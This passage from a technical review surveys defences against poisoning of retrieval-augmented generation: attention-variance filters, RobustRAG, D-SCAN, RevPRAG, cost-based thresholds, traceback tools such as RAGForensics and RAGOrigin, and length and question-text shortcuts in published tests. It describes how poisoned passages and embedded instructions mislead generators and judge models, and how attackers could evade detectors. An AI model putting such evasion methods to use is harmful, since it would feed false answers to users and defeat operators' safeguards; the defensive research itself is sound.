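The filter worked less well on the DeepSeek model, which, like many current models, writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the top five tokens counted, prompt injection on NQ succeeded 29.3% of the time, only slightly below the 33.0% without a defence. The score adds up attention over the whole output, so a long chain of reasoning may dilute the attention from the few tokens that state the answer. Measuring attention only from the final answer might help, but the experiments did not include this.

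### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) can also split the retrieved passages into groups of several and have the generator answer from each group alone. A poisoned passage then affects only its own group's answer.

Combining the answers is difficult because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Lalo Schifrin" and "Schifrin wrote it". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. Suppose ten passages, each in its own group, produce six answers containing "Schifrin", one containing "Williams" and three reading "I don't know". If the defender assumes at most one poisoned passage and keeps only keywords with a count above one, "Williams" is dropped. The generator then writes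 the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without the passages. A second version combines the groups' probabilities for each next token. No group can give a token a probability above 1, which limits how far a poisoned group can shift the total.

Because of these limits, Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that no passage an attacker could write would change the correct answer. On RealtimeQA, they report 71% accuracy on clean questions, compared with 69% without the defence, and they can prove that the answer stays correct under attack for 38% of questions. Most of their tests assumed one poisoned passage in ten. The other questions have no guarantee, though an attack on them may still fail. The Attention-Variance Filter provides no such guarantee for any question.

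Choudhary and colleagues compared their filter with the keyword version of RobustRAG. The figures below are averages over both attacks and the same three datasets. A response counts as correct if it contains the right answer and not the attacker's target answer.

| Generator | Correct under attack, filter | Correct under attack, RobustRAG | Attack success, filter | Attack success, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
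| Mistral-7B | 62% | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 53% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 59% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 41% | 40% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 62% | 7% | 3% |

The filter gave more correct answers with the two oldest models, while RobustRAG was better on both measures with GPT-4o. RobustRAG's advantage with Llama-3.1 comes almost entirely from the multiple-choice questions, which that model answered badly even without an attack. Strong generators may lose less accuracy when they answer from one passage at a time, but five models are too few to establish this.

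The filter does better than RobustRAG on HotpotQA, where single clean passages rarely yield an answer, so few clean answers compete with the complete one stated in a poisoned passage. With Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG succeeded 25% of the time against RobustRAG and 14.8% of the time against the filter when it counted the top five tokens. Answering from groups of passages could help with such questions, but each poisoned passage would then affect a larger share of the evidence.

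RobustRAG on single passages also runs the generator ten times for ten passages, plus once for the final answer. The filter needs about three runs if it removes a passage. Filtering first and then applying RobustRAG reduced attack success to an average of 1.2% across 18 combinations of model, dataset and attack, from 5.9% with the filter alone. Correct answers fell from 61% to 59%.

### A trained classifier for attention

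The Attention-Variance Filter uses one statistic and a fixed threshold. D-SCAN, which Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Context Bites*, instead trains a linear classifier on several measures of how attention is distributed. One of them starts from a passage's attention density, the attention it receives from the whole answer divided by its length. If $w_t$ is passage $t$'s share of the total density, the entropy of the set is

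$$H = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t \log w_t$$

With five passages and equal shares, the entropy is at its maximum of 1.61. If two poisoned passages have 40% each and the three clean ones share the remaining 20%, the entropy falls to 1.27. The classifier combines such measures for passages with similar ones for single tokens. To train it, the defender needs access to the generator's attention weights and retrieved sets labelled as clean or poisoned.

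Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN with Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets of questions that need several passages to answer. They replaced two of the five retrieved passages with PoisonedRAG text and generated ten answers per question. D-SCAN had an AUROC of 0.934 on 2Wiki, 0.833 on HotpotQA and 0.906 on Musique. With one answer per question, as in normal use, the scores fell to 0.874, 0.801 and 0.881. They don't report a false-positive rate at any detection threshold.

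Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model prompted to judge the passages, did nearly as well without training. Its AUROCs were 0.854, 0.788 and 0.850, which are 1 to 3 points below D-SCAN with a single answer. However, two larger Qwen models did much worse, and one was close to chance, so this approach seems unreliable.

Ren and colleagues also found that when the passages were poisoned, the generator assigned higher probabilities to the words it produced, and its ten answers agreed more closely with one another. A defender who treats low probabilities or inconsistent answers as a warning sign would therefore tend to trust the poisoned answers more than the clean ones.

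Kumar and Sahaym raise a serious objection to D-SCAN's test set. Its poisoned passages have 119 to 162 words, while every clean passage has exactly 100. Word count alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999, which is better than D-SCAN did on the same test.

This doesn't prove that D-SCAN uses length. Dividing attention by passage length may even reduce the effect of length on the measures for whole passages. But the measures for single tokens can change with the number of tokens in the prompt, and a poisoned set here has about 540 to 620 words, compared with 500 for a clean one. When Ren and colleagues left out the token measures, the AUROC fell to 0.862, 0.746 and 0.867. Some of that drop could come from losing real evidence of poisoning, and some from losing information about length. Rerunning the test with poisoned passages of 100 words would help separate the two.

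### Internal activations

Attention weights show where a model takes information from. The model's activations, the values that each layer computes for each token, also reflect what it does with that information. RevPRAG, by Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), uses these to classify an answer as correct or poisoned, but it doesn't determine which passage was responsible for a poisoned answer.

RevPRAG collects the activations of the last prompt token from every layer. The generator computes these just before it writes the first word of the answer, so in principle the defender could stop a poisoned answer before it begins. A neural network then converts the activations into a vector. During training, the network receives three examples at a time, an anchor $a$, another example $b$ of the same class and an example $c$ of the other class. It learns to reduce the loss

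$$L = \max\big(d(a,b) - d(a,c) + \text{margin},\ 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The loss is zero once the example of the other class is farther from the anchor than the example of the same class by at least the margin. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG compares its vector with those of 100 labelled examples and assigns the label of the nearest one.

Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on five open models, from GPT2-XL to Llama-2-13B, using NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with five poisoned passages injected per question. It missed an average of 1.6% of poisoned answers (range 0.1% to 3.0%) and wrongly flagged an average of 2.0% of correct ones (range 0.1% to 7.0%). HotpotQA was the hardest dataset, with false-positive rates of 6.1% for Llama-2-7B and 7.0% for Llama-2-13B. With one poisoned passage instead of five, the miss rate on HotpotQA was still 1.1% to 3.0% across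 three models. Classification takes about two milliseconds.

These are the best published figures for any method in this section, but they come from an easier task than a deployed system faces. Tan and colleagues trained RevPRAG to separate correct answers based on accurate passages from the attacker's target answers based on poisoned ones. A real system also gives wrong answers without an attack, when retrieval fails or the generator misreads a passage. RevPRAG might label these as poisoned, and the reported false-positive rate doesn't include them.

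RevPRAG also did much worse when Ren and colleagues tested it. On HotpotQA, Tan and colleagues report a miss rate of 2.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.7% with Llama-3-8B, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.956. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.713 with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Their test included failed attacks, which RevPRAG was not trained to flag, and they were evaluating a competitor to their own method. Kumar and Sahaym found no public code for RevPRAG, so outsiders can't easily tell which result is more representative.

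RevPRAG needs labelled examples from the model it protects. Activations differ between models, so an operator who replaces the generator would have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. New kinds of attack may also require new examples. RevPRAG did about as well on two other attacks as on PoisonedRAG, but Tan and colleagues don't report testing the classifier on an attack that was absent from its training data.

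### Attention is not proof of influence

Attention is only a proxy for influence, partly because a passage's position affects how much attention it receives. D-SCAN detected poison well even when the attack failed to produce the target answer. This is useful to a defender who wants to find every planted passage, but it shows that unusual attention doesn't always mean a changed answer. An attacker can also lower a passage's attention score while keeping some of its effect, as a later section describes.

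Rerunning the generator without a passage tests more directly whether that passage drives the answer. The Attention-Variance Filter already generates a new answer after each removal, so comparing it with the previous answer requires little more than saving the previous one. If the answer changes, it is worth checking against another source.

For a closed model, the attention scores have to come from an open one. Choudhary and colleagues ran the filter with Mistral-7B and then gave GPT-4o the remaining passages. This reduced attack success about as much as it did when Mistral-7B also wrote the answers. Accuracy on clean questions fell by 6.3 points with GPT-4o and 5.7 with Mistral-7B, so using another model's scores seems to have lowered accuracy only slightly more.

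The method works when the same passage misleads both models. If a passage misleads only the closed model, the open model may answer correctly with its attention spread evenly, and the filter then keeps the passage. The filter can also remove a passage that misleads the open model but would not have harmed the closed model's answer. GPT-4o is from 2024 and Mistral-7B from 2023, and a current closed model may differ more from a small open one. A defender could reduce the mismatch by giving the open model the closed model's finished answer and measuring the attention from those words, so that the score at least concerns the answer the user will receive.

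## Setting the threshold and handling false alarms

The right threshold for a detector depends on how rare poisoned passages are among those it examines, and on how much harm false alarms and missed detections cause.

### Scanning a whole corpus

The NQ corpus has 2,681,468 passages. Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned ones, five for each of 100 target questions, and a detector at ingestion catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%.

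| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Clean | 26,815 | 2,654,653 | 2,681,468 |

Only 475 of the 27,290 flags are right, or 1.7%. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 455 hours. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the passages is poisoned, $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\Pr[\text{poisoned} \mid \text{flagged}] = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

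A flag is still informative, because it raises the probability that a passage is poisoned from about 1 in 5,400 to 1 in 57. Lowering the miss rate would hardly improve that probability, since even if the detector caught all 500 poisoned passages, only 1.8% of its flags would be right. The false-positive rate matters much more. It would have to fall to about 0.018%, or fewer than two clean passages in 10,000, for half of the flags to be right. Few published tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. Kumar and Sahaym, for example, evaluated each filter on 400 candidate passages per corpus.

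An operator can also require two detectors to agree. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its errors independently, both would flag about 451 poisoned and 268 clean passages, and 63% of those flags would be right. Two perplexity-based detectors would share most of their errors, so the second should use different evidence, such as the passage's source.

### Filtering ten passages at a time

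The proportion of retrieved passages that are poisoned depends on the question. If five of ten are poisoned, 99% of the same detector's flags are right, but if nobody has attacked the question, every flag is wrong. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions a day, retrieving ten passages for each, and ten of the questions are targets with five poisoned passages each. The detector then flags about 48 poisoned and 1,000 clean passages a day, so fewer than 5% of its flags are right.

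A filter that removes passages automatically needs no reviewer, but its false alarms cost the generator evidence. If errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one of ten clean passages is

$$1-(1-f)^{10}$$

If a filter checks ten clean passages per question and its errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 5% removes at least one passage from 40% of questions, although the average loss is only half a passage per question. At a rate of 1%, just under 10% of questions lose a passage. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because passages retrieved for one question often share a format or a source. If the errors always occurred together, a 5% rate would affect only 5% of questions, but each of those would lose all ten passages.

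Losing one passage is usually harmless when several others repeat the answer. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of clean passages, and its errors are independent. If four clean passages say that Lalo Schifrin wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme, the filter removes all four about once in 160,000 questions. If only one passage has the answer, as with the travel-allowance memo described earlier, the system loses the answer once in 20 questions. The risk may be higher in practice, because a filter that measures influence or closeness to the question is especially likely to flag such a passage. An operator can check this by measuring the false-positive rate separately for clean passages that contain the correct answer.

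### Published threshold rules

Most published filters flag scores above a chosen quantile of clean scores, flag scores above a fixed constant, or remove a set number of passages. Kumar and Sahaym compared the false-positive rate each rule implies with the rate they measured, using PoisonedRAG passages on four corpora (NQ, medical, financial and legal). They regenerated the poison from the published template for every corpus except NQ.

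| Filter | Rule | Nominal rate | Measured rate (mean) | Range over corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 99th percentile of clean scores | 1% | 0.3% | 0.0–0.5% |
| RAGuard | 2.5% tails of clean scores | 10% | 9.8% | 6.5–11.5% |
| DRS | 99th percentile of clean scores | 1% | 10.3% | 3.5–15.4% |
| TrustRAG clustering stage | Fixed limits of 0.88 and 0.25 | None | 24.4% | 1.4–66.5% |
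| Contradiction filter | Fixed limit of 0.5 | None | 42.0% | 18.5–53.2% |
| Duplicate filter | Exact or near match | None | 3.9% | 0.0–15.0% |
| RAGDefender | Removes an estimated number | None | 5.7% | 2.5–11.9% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | Fixed limit of 0.5 | None | 2.1% | 0.0–5.9% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer | Limit derived from costs | None | 2.6% | 0.0–7.9% |

Of these rules, only a quantile targets a particular false-positive rate, but it needs enough clean passages to do so. Kumar and Sahaym set the perplexity threshold on at most 200, so the 99th percentile was the second-highest score. Even if new passages come from the same distribution, the 90% range for the true false-positive rate at such a threshold is 0.2% to 2.4%. With 20,000 independent clean passages, that range would be about 0.9% to 1.1%.

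The clean passages used to set the threshold must also resemble those the filter will examine. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) sets the thresholds of two filters at the highest score among 1,000 random clean passages, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. On NQ with the E5 retriever, the filter based on the length of the embedding vector flagged 9% to 28% of the clean passages it examined, depending on the attack. Those passages ranked high for the target question and apparently had longer vectors than random ones. The other filter, based on perplexity, flagged almost no clean passages but missed all the poison from all nine attacks. A similar mismatch may explain part of the result for DRS, whose threshold came from the top 50 passages for each question, although the filter then examined only the top ten.

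A fixed constant needs no clean data, but its false-positive rate can change greatly from one corpus to another, as TrustRAG's did. The Attention-Variance Filter also uses a constant threshold. The contradiction filter from the ReliabilityRAG defence uses a language model to estimate whether each pair of passages contradict each other. It treats an estimate above 0.5 as a conflict and keeps the largest group of passages that has no conflicts. It removed 42% of the clean passages on average and missed 79% to 100% of the poison. Five poisoned passages that agree can easily form the largest group among ten candidates, and the filter then removes the clean passages that contradict them.

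A filter that always removes two of every ten passages has a false-positive rate of 20% on questions without poison. RAGDefender avoids some of these false positives by estimating how many passages to remove for each question. However, Kumar and Sahaym tested only target questions, so its 5.7% doesn't show how many passages it would remove on ordinary questions. The same caution applies to the rest of the table, particularly to filters that compare passages with one another.

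### A threshold from costs

None of these published rules accounts for how harmful a mistake would be. For a medical service, a false answer might be far worse than a missing passage, while for an internal search tool the two might matter about equally. Kumar and Sahaym set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, adapting a standard rule from cost-sensitive classification that they credit to Elkan.

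Let $p$ be the probability that a passage is poisoned, $C_M$ the cost of letting a poisoned passage through, and $C_B$ the cost of blocking a clean one. Passing the passage then has an expected cost of $pC_M$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_B$. Blocking is at least as good when

$$(1-p)\,C_B \le p\,C_M$$

Dividing both sides by $C_B$ and writing $r = C_M/C_B$ gives $1-p \le pr$, so the operator should block when

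$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, $r = 1$ and the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, $r = 10$ and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A passage with a 20% chance of being poisoned passes under the first threshold but is blocked under the second. If a false block counts as a loss of 1, then with $r = 10$ the expected loss is 2 from passing the passage and 0.8 from blocking it.

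The rule also applies to the corpus scan, where a flagged passage has a 1.7% chance of being poisoned. Deleting every flagged passage is worthwhile only if missing a poisoned passage does at least 56 times as much harm as losing a clean one.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities. Among passages that a detector gives a 9% probability of being poisoned, about 9% should be poisoned. Perplexity and cosine similarity aren't probabilities, and a classifier's output is often badly calibrated even when it ranks passages well.

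Calibration also depends on how common poison is. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on sets where 34% of the passages were poisoned, but the share in their tests ranged from 9% to 75%. Suppose such a scorer gives a passage a 90% probability of being poisoned, or odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in the calibration data were 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52, so the passage's features multiplied the odds by about 17. If only 1% of the passages in use are poisoned, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same features give a probability of about 15%. The operator should still block this passage if $r = 10$, but let it through if $r = 1$.

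This correction for prevalence works only if poisoned and clean passages otherwise look as they did in the calibration data. On the medical poison padded with shuffled words, the scorer missed nearly every poisoned passage at its threshold, and its probabilities were off by an average of 47 percentage points. Setting the threshold from clean scores can catch some of the missed passages. On a version padded with ordinary prose, this lowered the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate by 1.5 percentage points.

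The choice of threshold often makes no difference. In 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and attack, the cost rule and a fixed threshold of 50% gave the same decision for every passage. In five of the 12, $r$ was 1, so the two rules were the same. In the other seven, no score fell between the two thresholds.

The cost rule also treats each passage separately and assigns the same cost to every false block. On padded legal passages, applying it to RAGuard's scores reduced the calculated cost per 1,000 questions from 18,460 to 3,915, but only by blocking more than half of the clean passages. That might be acceptable if most answers appear in several passages. Otherwise, the calculation greatly understates the harm, because losing the only passage with the answer does more harm than losing one of five copies. An operator could use a higher $C_B$ for a passage whose content appears nowhere else in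 the retrieved set, which lowers $r$ and raises the threshold for blocking it.

### What to do with a flagged passage

Dropping a flagged passage is the simplest response, and a live filter can do it without delay. At ingestion, holding the passage outside the searchable corpus is safer than deleting it, because the operator can restore it after a false alarm.

A person can also review uncertain cases. Let $a$ be the cost of a review divided by the cost of a false block, and suppose the reviewer is always right. Reviewing then costs less than both passing and blocking when

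$$\frac{a}{r} < p < 1-a$$

With $r = 10$ and $a = 0.2$, the operator should send passages with probabilities between 2% and 80% to a reviewer, block those above 80%, and pass those below 2%. The flags from the corpus scan fall just below this range, so reviewing all of them would not quite be worthwhile. Kumar and Sahaym include review in their cost model, but they don't test it in their main results. Grouping flags by source would reduce the work, because one decision about a compromised website can settle many passages. But a live filter has to pass or drop a passage before a reviewer can check it, because the user is waiting for an answer.

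Down-ranking is less drastic. The flagged passage stays in the corpus, but the filter subtracts a penalty from its retrieval score, so it may fall out of the retrieved set. A passage flagged by mistake can still reach the generator if it is far more relevant than the others.

### Intrusion detection, where false alarms are expensive

In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) use down-ranking in a system that looks for network attacks. For each new flow (a summary of one network connection), the system retrieves similar past flows with their labels, and the language model Mistral-7B classifies the new flow as benign or as a known type of attack. An attacker can poison the corpus by adding records of real attacks labeled "benign".

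A network intrusion detector can tolerate very few false alarms. Of the 3.54 million flows in the dataset, 97.47% are benign. A large network handles millions of flows a day, and if one million of them are benign, a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms daily. Apurba and colleagues cite Axelsson, who called this the base-rate fallacy and argued that it makes many intrusion detectors unusable.

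Wrongly deleting records from the corpus could also be costly, because some attacks are very rare. The dataset contains only 246 flows from worms, for instance, so removing even a few worm records from a small corpus could leave the model without examples. The defence therefore lowers a suspicious record's rank and doesn't delete it. Its most effective check compares the record's embedding with the average embedding of each class. If $\delta_\ell$ is the distance to the average for the record's stated label and $\delta_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest average, the penalty is approximately

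$$\frac{\delta_\ell-\delta_{\min}}{\delta_\ell}$$

For example, a record labelled benign might be at a distance of 0.9 from the benign average but only 0.3 from the average for one type of attack. The penalty is 0.67, which the system multiplies by a weight of 0.3 and subtracts from the retrieval score, lowering it by 0.2. A record whose nearest average matches its label gets no such penalty, although the system still checks whether it is an outlier within its class. This check depends on labels, which ordinary documents don't have.

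Apurba and colleagues report that down-ranking worked better than removal. Recovery, measured relative to the system's performance without an attack or defence, was 1.0 with 1% of the corpus poisoned and 0.57 with 30%. However, the system is a weak detector even without an attack. Its macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, was 0.27, compared with 0.68 for XGBoost on the same 499 flows. The researchers recommend using the system alongside a conventional classifier like XGBoost.

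The published false-positive rates also don't measure how many false alarms an analyst would receive. One neural network in the comparison labelled every flow benign, so it never raised an alarm, but its listed false-positive rate is 10%. This rate is an average over ten classes. Every attack labelled benign counts as a false positive for the benign class, so that class has a rate of 100% and the other nine have 0%. The 9.2% listed for the retrieval system was calculated by combining the classes differently, so the two rates aren't comparable. It also doesn't show the share of benign flows that the system labels as attacks, which is what an operator needs to know.

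### Tracing poison after a wrong answer

A user's complaint changes the base rate. The operator no longer has to search millions of passages for a few hundred poisoned ones, because any passage that caused the answer was among the few retrieved for that question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this in a system called RAGForensics, which works as follows:

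1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The system retrieves the top five passages for that question.
3. A language model examines each passage separately and judges whether it encourages the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore its own knowledge and whether the answer is true.
4. The system removes the passages that the model flags, and retrieves again from the rest of the corpus.
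5. It stops when it has found five passages that the model considers clean.

Repeating the retrieval matters because an attacker may have planted more than five passages. If the operator removed only the first five, the others could take their place and cause the same wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on both versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that embeds instructions, using NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset, with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o-mini as both generator and judge. The miss rate was 0% to 3.2%, and the false-positive rate was 0.4% to 2.7%. If the judge examines five poisoned and five clean passages, about 97% of the passages it flags would be poisoned even at the worst of these rates, compared with 1.7% in the corpus scan. The miss rate stayed below 5% when they altered the poison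 to mislead the judge.

RAGForensics does much worse when the attacker wants the system to refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team that developed it, later tested it on NQ and HotpotQA with the E5 retriever while working on a second tracing system, RAGOrigin. RAGForensics missed at most 1% of the poison from five attacks that aim at a specific answer, but 54% to 87% of the poison from four that aim at a refusal. On NQ, those four attacks still succeeded 68% to 93% of the time after the operator removed everything it had flagged. The researchers blame instructions in the poisoned passages, which mislead the judging model. A refusal also contains no claim to match with a passage, which probably makes the judgment harder.

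RAGOrigin uses numerical scores instead of a model's verdict. It takes passages in order of rank, five at a time, and has the generator answer from each batch alone. It stops when half of the batches no longer produce the reported answer. If the poison fills only the first batch, this happens after two batches, so the system examines ten passages. It then scores each one on three measures:

- the similarity of its embedding to the question's;
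- how well a language model can predict the question from the passage;
- how well the model can predict the reported answer from the passage and the question.

RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale, averages them, and splits the passages into two groups with k-means. It treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned, so nobody has to set a threshold. Across nine attacks and five datasets, its false-positive rate was at most 3% and its miss rate at most about 1%. It took around two seconds per complaint on a server with eight graphics processors. But k-means produces two groups even when every passage is clean, unless all the scores are equal. RAGOrigin is therefore suitable only when the operator already has good reason to suspect poisoning.

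A wrong answer can also be the generator's own mistake. To check for this, the operator can remove the passages that RAGForensics flagged and ask the question again. If the wrong answer remains, Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisoning didn't cause it, and the operator can restore the passages. If the answer changes, the system relied on those passages, but an attacker may not have written them.

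False complaints are a more serious problem because RAGForensics doesn't check whether the reported answer is wrong. If someone reported a correct answer, the judge would probably flag the passages that support it, and the system would remove good evidence from the corpus. The published tests assume that users report honestly, so the operator should verify the complaint against another source before deleting anything.

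Removing a whole passage can also discard useful text, especially if the attacker changed one sentence in a long and otherwise accurate page. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) describe RAGCharacter, which looks for the specific words responsible for a wrong answer. It logs the exact prompt behind every answer. After a complaint, it reruns the generator with one passage hidden at a time to find the passage whose absence weakens the wrong answer most. It then does the same with sentences and shorter phrases inside that passage.

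Suppose the system has answered that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One of the three retrieved passages correctly names Canberra, another says that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and the third claims that Sydney is the capital. Searching the passages for "Sydney" would flag the second as well as the third, even though the second is accurate. Hiding each passage in turn shows that the third caused the wrong answer.

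RAGCharacter needs the original prompt because the corpus may have changed since the user received the answer, and a new search might return different passages. An operator who wants to trace poison later therefore has to start logging prompts before an attack. Editing the poisoned sentence out of a stored passage changes the passage's embedding and may change its rank, so the question is worth running through the whole system again.

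## Checking what a detection test has measured

A detector's miss rate and false-positive rate describe its performance on the passages in one test. Researchers often generate the poisoned passages with a single script, so these may share features unrelated to being false. Suppose every poisoned passage in a test has about 40 words and every clean one about 200. A detector that only counts words would get a perfect score, and an attacker could evade it by adding a paragraph. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

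In their October 2026 preprint, Kumar and Sahaym argue that two shortcuts appear in much of the published work on RAG poisoning. They give a simple check for each that requires only the poisoned passages and the clean corpus.

### Two checks on the test poison

Containment is the share of poisoned passages that contain their target question word for word. To compute it, put the question and the passage in lower case, strip the punctuation and collapse the spaces, then search for the question as one unbroken string. If $P$ is the set of poisoned passages and $q_x$ is the target question of passage $x$,

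$$\text{containment} = \frac{\left|\{x \in P : \mathrm{norm}(q_x)\ \text{occurs in}\ \mathrm{norm}(x)\}\right|}{|P|}$$

The question about *Mission: Impossible* becomes "who wrote the theme song for mission impossible". A passage that opens with the question and then credits John Williams counts as containing it, but "John Williams wrote the theme song for Mission: Impossible" doesn't, even though it shares almost every word.

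Length overlap compares word counts. Let $\ell_5$ and $\ell_{95}$ be the 5th and 95th percentiles of length in the clean corpus, and $|x|$ the number of words in passage $x$. Then

$$\text{length overlap} = \frac{\left|\{x \in P : \ell_5 \le |x| \le \ell_{95}\}\right|}{|P|}$$

An overlap of 0 means almost any poisoned passage stands out by its length. Kumar and Sahaym computed both numbers for black-box PoisonedRAG on their four corpora. The last column, $\ell_{95}/\ell_5$, shows how much the clean passages vary in length.

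| Corpus | Containment | Length overlap | Median poison length | Spread of clean lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37 words | 24.4 |
| Medical | 1.00 | 0.00 | 42 words | 2.6 |
| Financial | 1.00 | 0.91 | 46 words | 5.6 |
| Legal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 85 words | 1.0 |

The legal result reflects the corpus more than the attack. Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length falls outside the corpus's range of lengths.

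A high overlap in length can also be misleading. On NQ, every poisoned passage is within the clean range, but that range is very wide and the poison is near its short end (the median clean passage has 81 words). Ranking passages from shortest to longest detects the poison with an AUROC of 0.806. On the financial corpus, the poison tends to be longer than the clean text, so ranking from longest to shortest gives 0.902. The AUROC of word count alone is therefore a better test for a length shortcut than the overlap, and Kumar and Sahaym report it too.

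Containment depends on which text a researcher tests. The archive that Zou and colleagues released with PoisonedRAG stores only the false claims, and their code puts the question in front of each claim when inserting it into the corpus. The same attack therefore has a containment of 0 in the archive and 1 in the corpus. The passages in CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues' attack that needs only one passage per question, also include the question. TrojanRAG's released passages don't contain the question, but they are mostly 10 to 36 words long in a corpus where every clean passage has 100 words.

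### How much a single feature can achieve

Kumar and Sahaym built a reference detector that does little more than search each passage for the question. On NQ, it missed none of the PoisonedRAG passages and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the clean ones, beating all seven published filters they tested. On the medical corpus, a second reference detector that only counts words made no errors. If a published filter does no better than these two on the same test, there is no evidence from that test that it does more than match the question or count words.

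In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) independently found that a simple check for the question text kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt-injection attack below 12% on three datasets and three open models.

Attackers outside the laboratory also have a reason to include the question, since it gets their passages retrieved. On MS MARCO with PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues found that leaving it out lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 91% to 57%, a somewhat larger drop than the one on NQ described earlier. An operator should probably run the string search anyway, since it takes little compute and catches the standard attacks as published. It will also flag legitimate pages that repeat a user's question, such as FAQs.

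An attacker who still succeeds more than half the time without including the question in the poisoned passage has little reason to include it and make the passage easier to detect. On HotpotQA, leaving out the question did not reduce the attack's success rate. Showing that a filter recognises poisoned content therefore requires testing it on poisoned passages that omit the question.

### The survey of published tests

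Kumar and Sahaym went through 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, looking at the articles, the released code and the released passages.

| Poison in the test | Evaluations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the target question | 8 | TrustRAG, RAGDefender, RAGForensics, RAGOrigin |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 | RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG, the Attention-Variance Filter, D-SCAN |
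| Built in another way | 2 | GMTP |
| Could not determine | 6 | RAGuard, RevPRAG, DRS |

Three of the eight use the relevant line of PoisonedRAG's code unchanged, and a fourth released 500 poisoned passages, each containing its question. According to their articles, the other four also include the question in the poison. In the second group, researchers often repeated the false claim, up to ten times in one passage, to help it outweigh the clean passages. D-SCAN's length cue, described earlier, also belongs in this group.

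Twelve of the 21 evaluations reported no false-positive rate at the operating point they used. This count is fairly strict, since it seems to include DRS, which reports only the target rate used to set its threshold, and RAGDefender, which reports a related rate on one dataset. RobustRAG doesn't flag passages, so it has no such rate to report. Even so, most of these evaluations don't show how much clean material a filter removed to reach its result. Only one of the 21 reported a ranking measure such as AUROC.

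Three evaluations describe a test without the question, but they report only the attack success rate at one fixed threshold. In two of them, the filter stopped working. The third, TrustRAG, describes the question-free version as the default in its article, but the released attack code always adds the question.

A detector doesn't necessarily use a shortcut that is present in the test poison. RAGForensics, for instance, has a language model judge whether a passage supports the reported answer, and that judgment could well be the same if the passage didn't contain the question. Rerunning the detector on poison without the shortcut would show whether the detector relies on it.

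### Deleting the question

Kumar and Sahaym did this on NQ with the passages that Zou and colleagues had released. They ran each filter on the passages as PoisonedRAG's code inserts them, then deleted only the question from the front of every passage and ran the filters again. Before the deletion, 99% of the poisoned passages were among the ten candidates for their question, compared with 93% after it.

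Each cell gives the miss rate and then the false-positive rate, at the threshold each filter normally uses.

| Filter | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG clustering stage | 0.0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% |
| DRS | 85.4% / 15.4% | 93.0% / 16.4% |
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
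| Kumar and Sahaym's trained scorer | 1.5% / 1.0% | 11.8% / 1.4% |
| Search for the question | 0.0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, the largest drop among the published filters. One of its tests flags passages that are unusually similar to the question, and a passage that begins with the question is very similar to it. Deleting the question reduces that similarity, but it also changes the wording of the passage's first half, which RAGuard compares with the second. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

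TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less, as in the rerun of their released code, because the false claims still resemble one another. (The search for the question still caught 12% of the passages because its score also counts shared words.)

The trained scorer still seems to have performed well after the deletion, with an AUROC of 0.990. Kumar and Sahaym had trained it on poison from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They think it detected the poison by its length rather than its meaning, since the released passages are short for this corpus.

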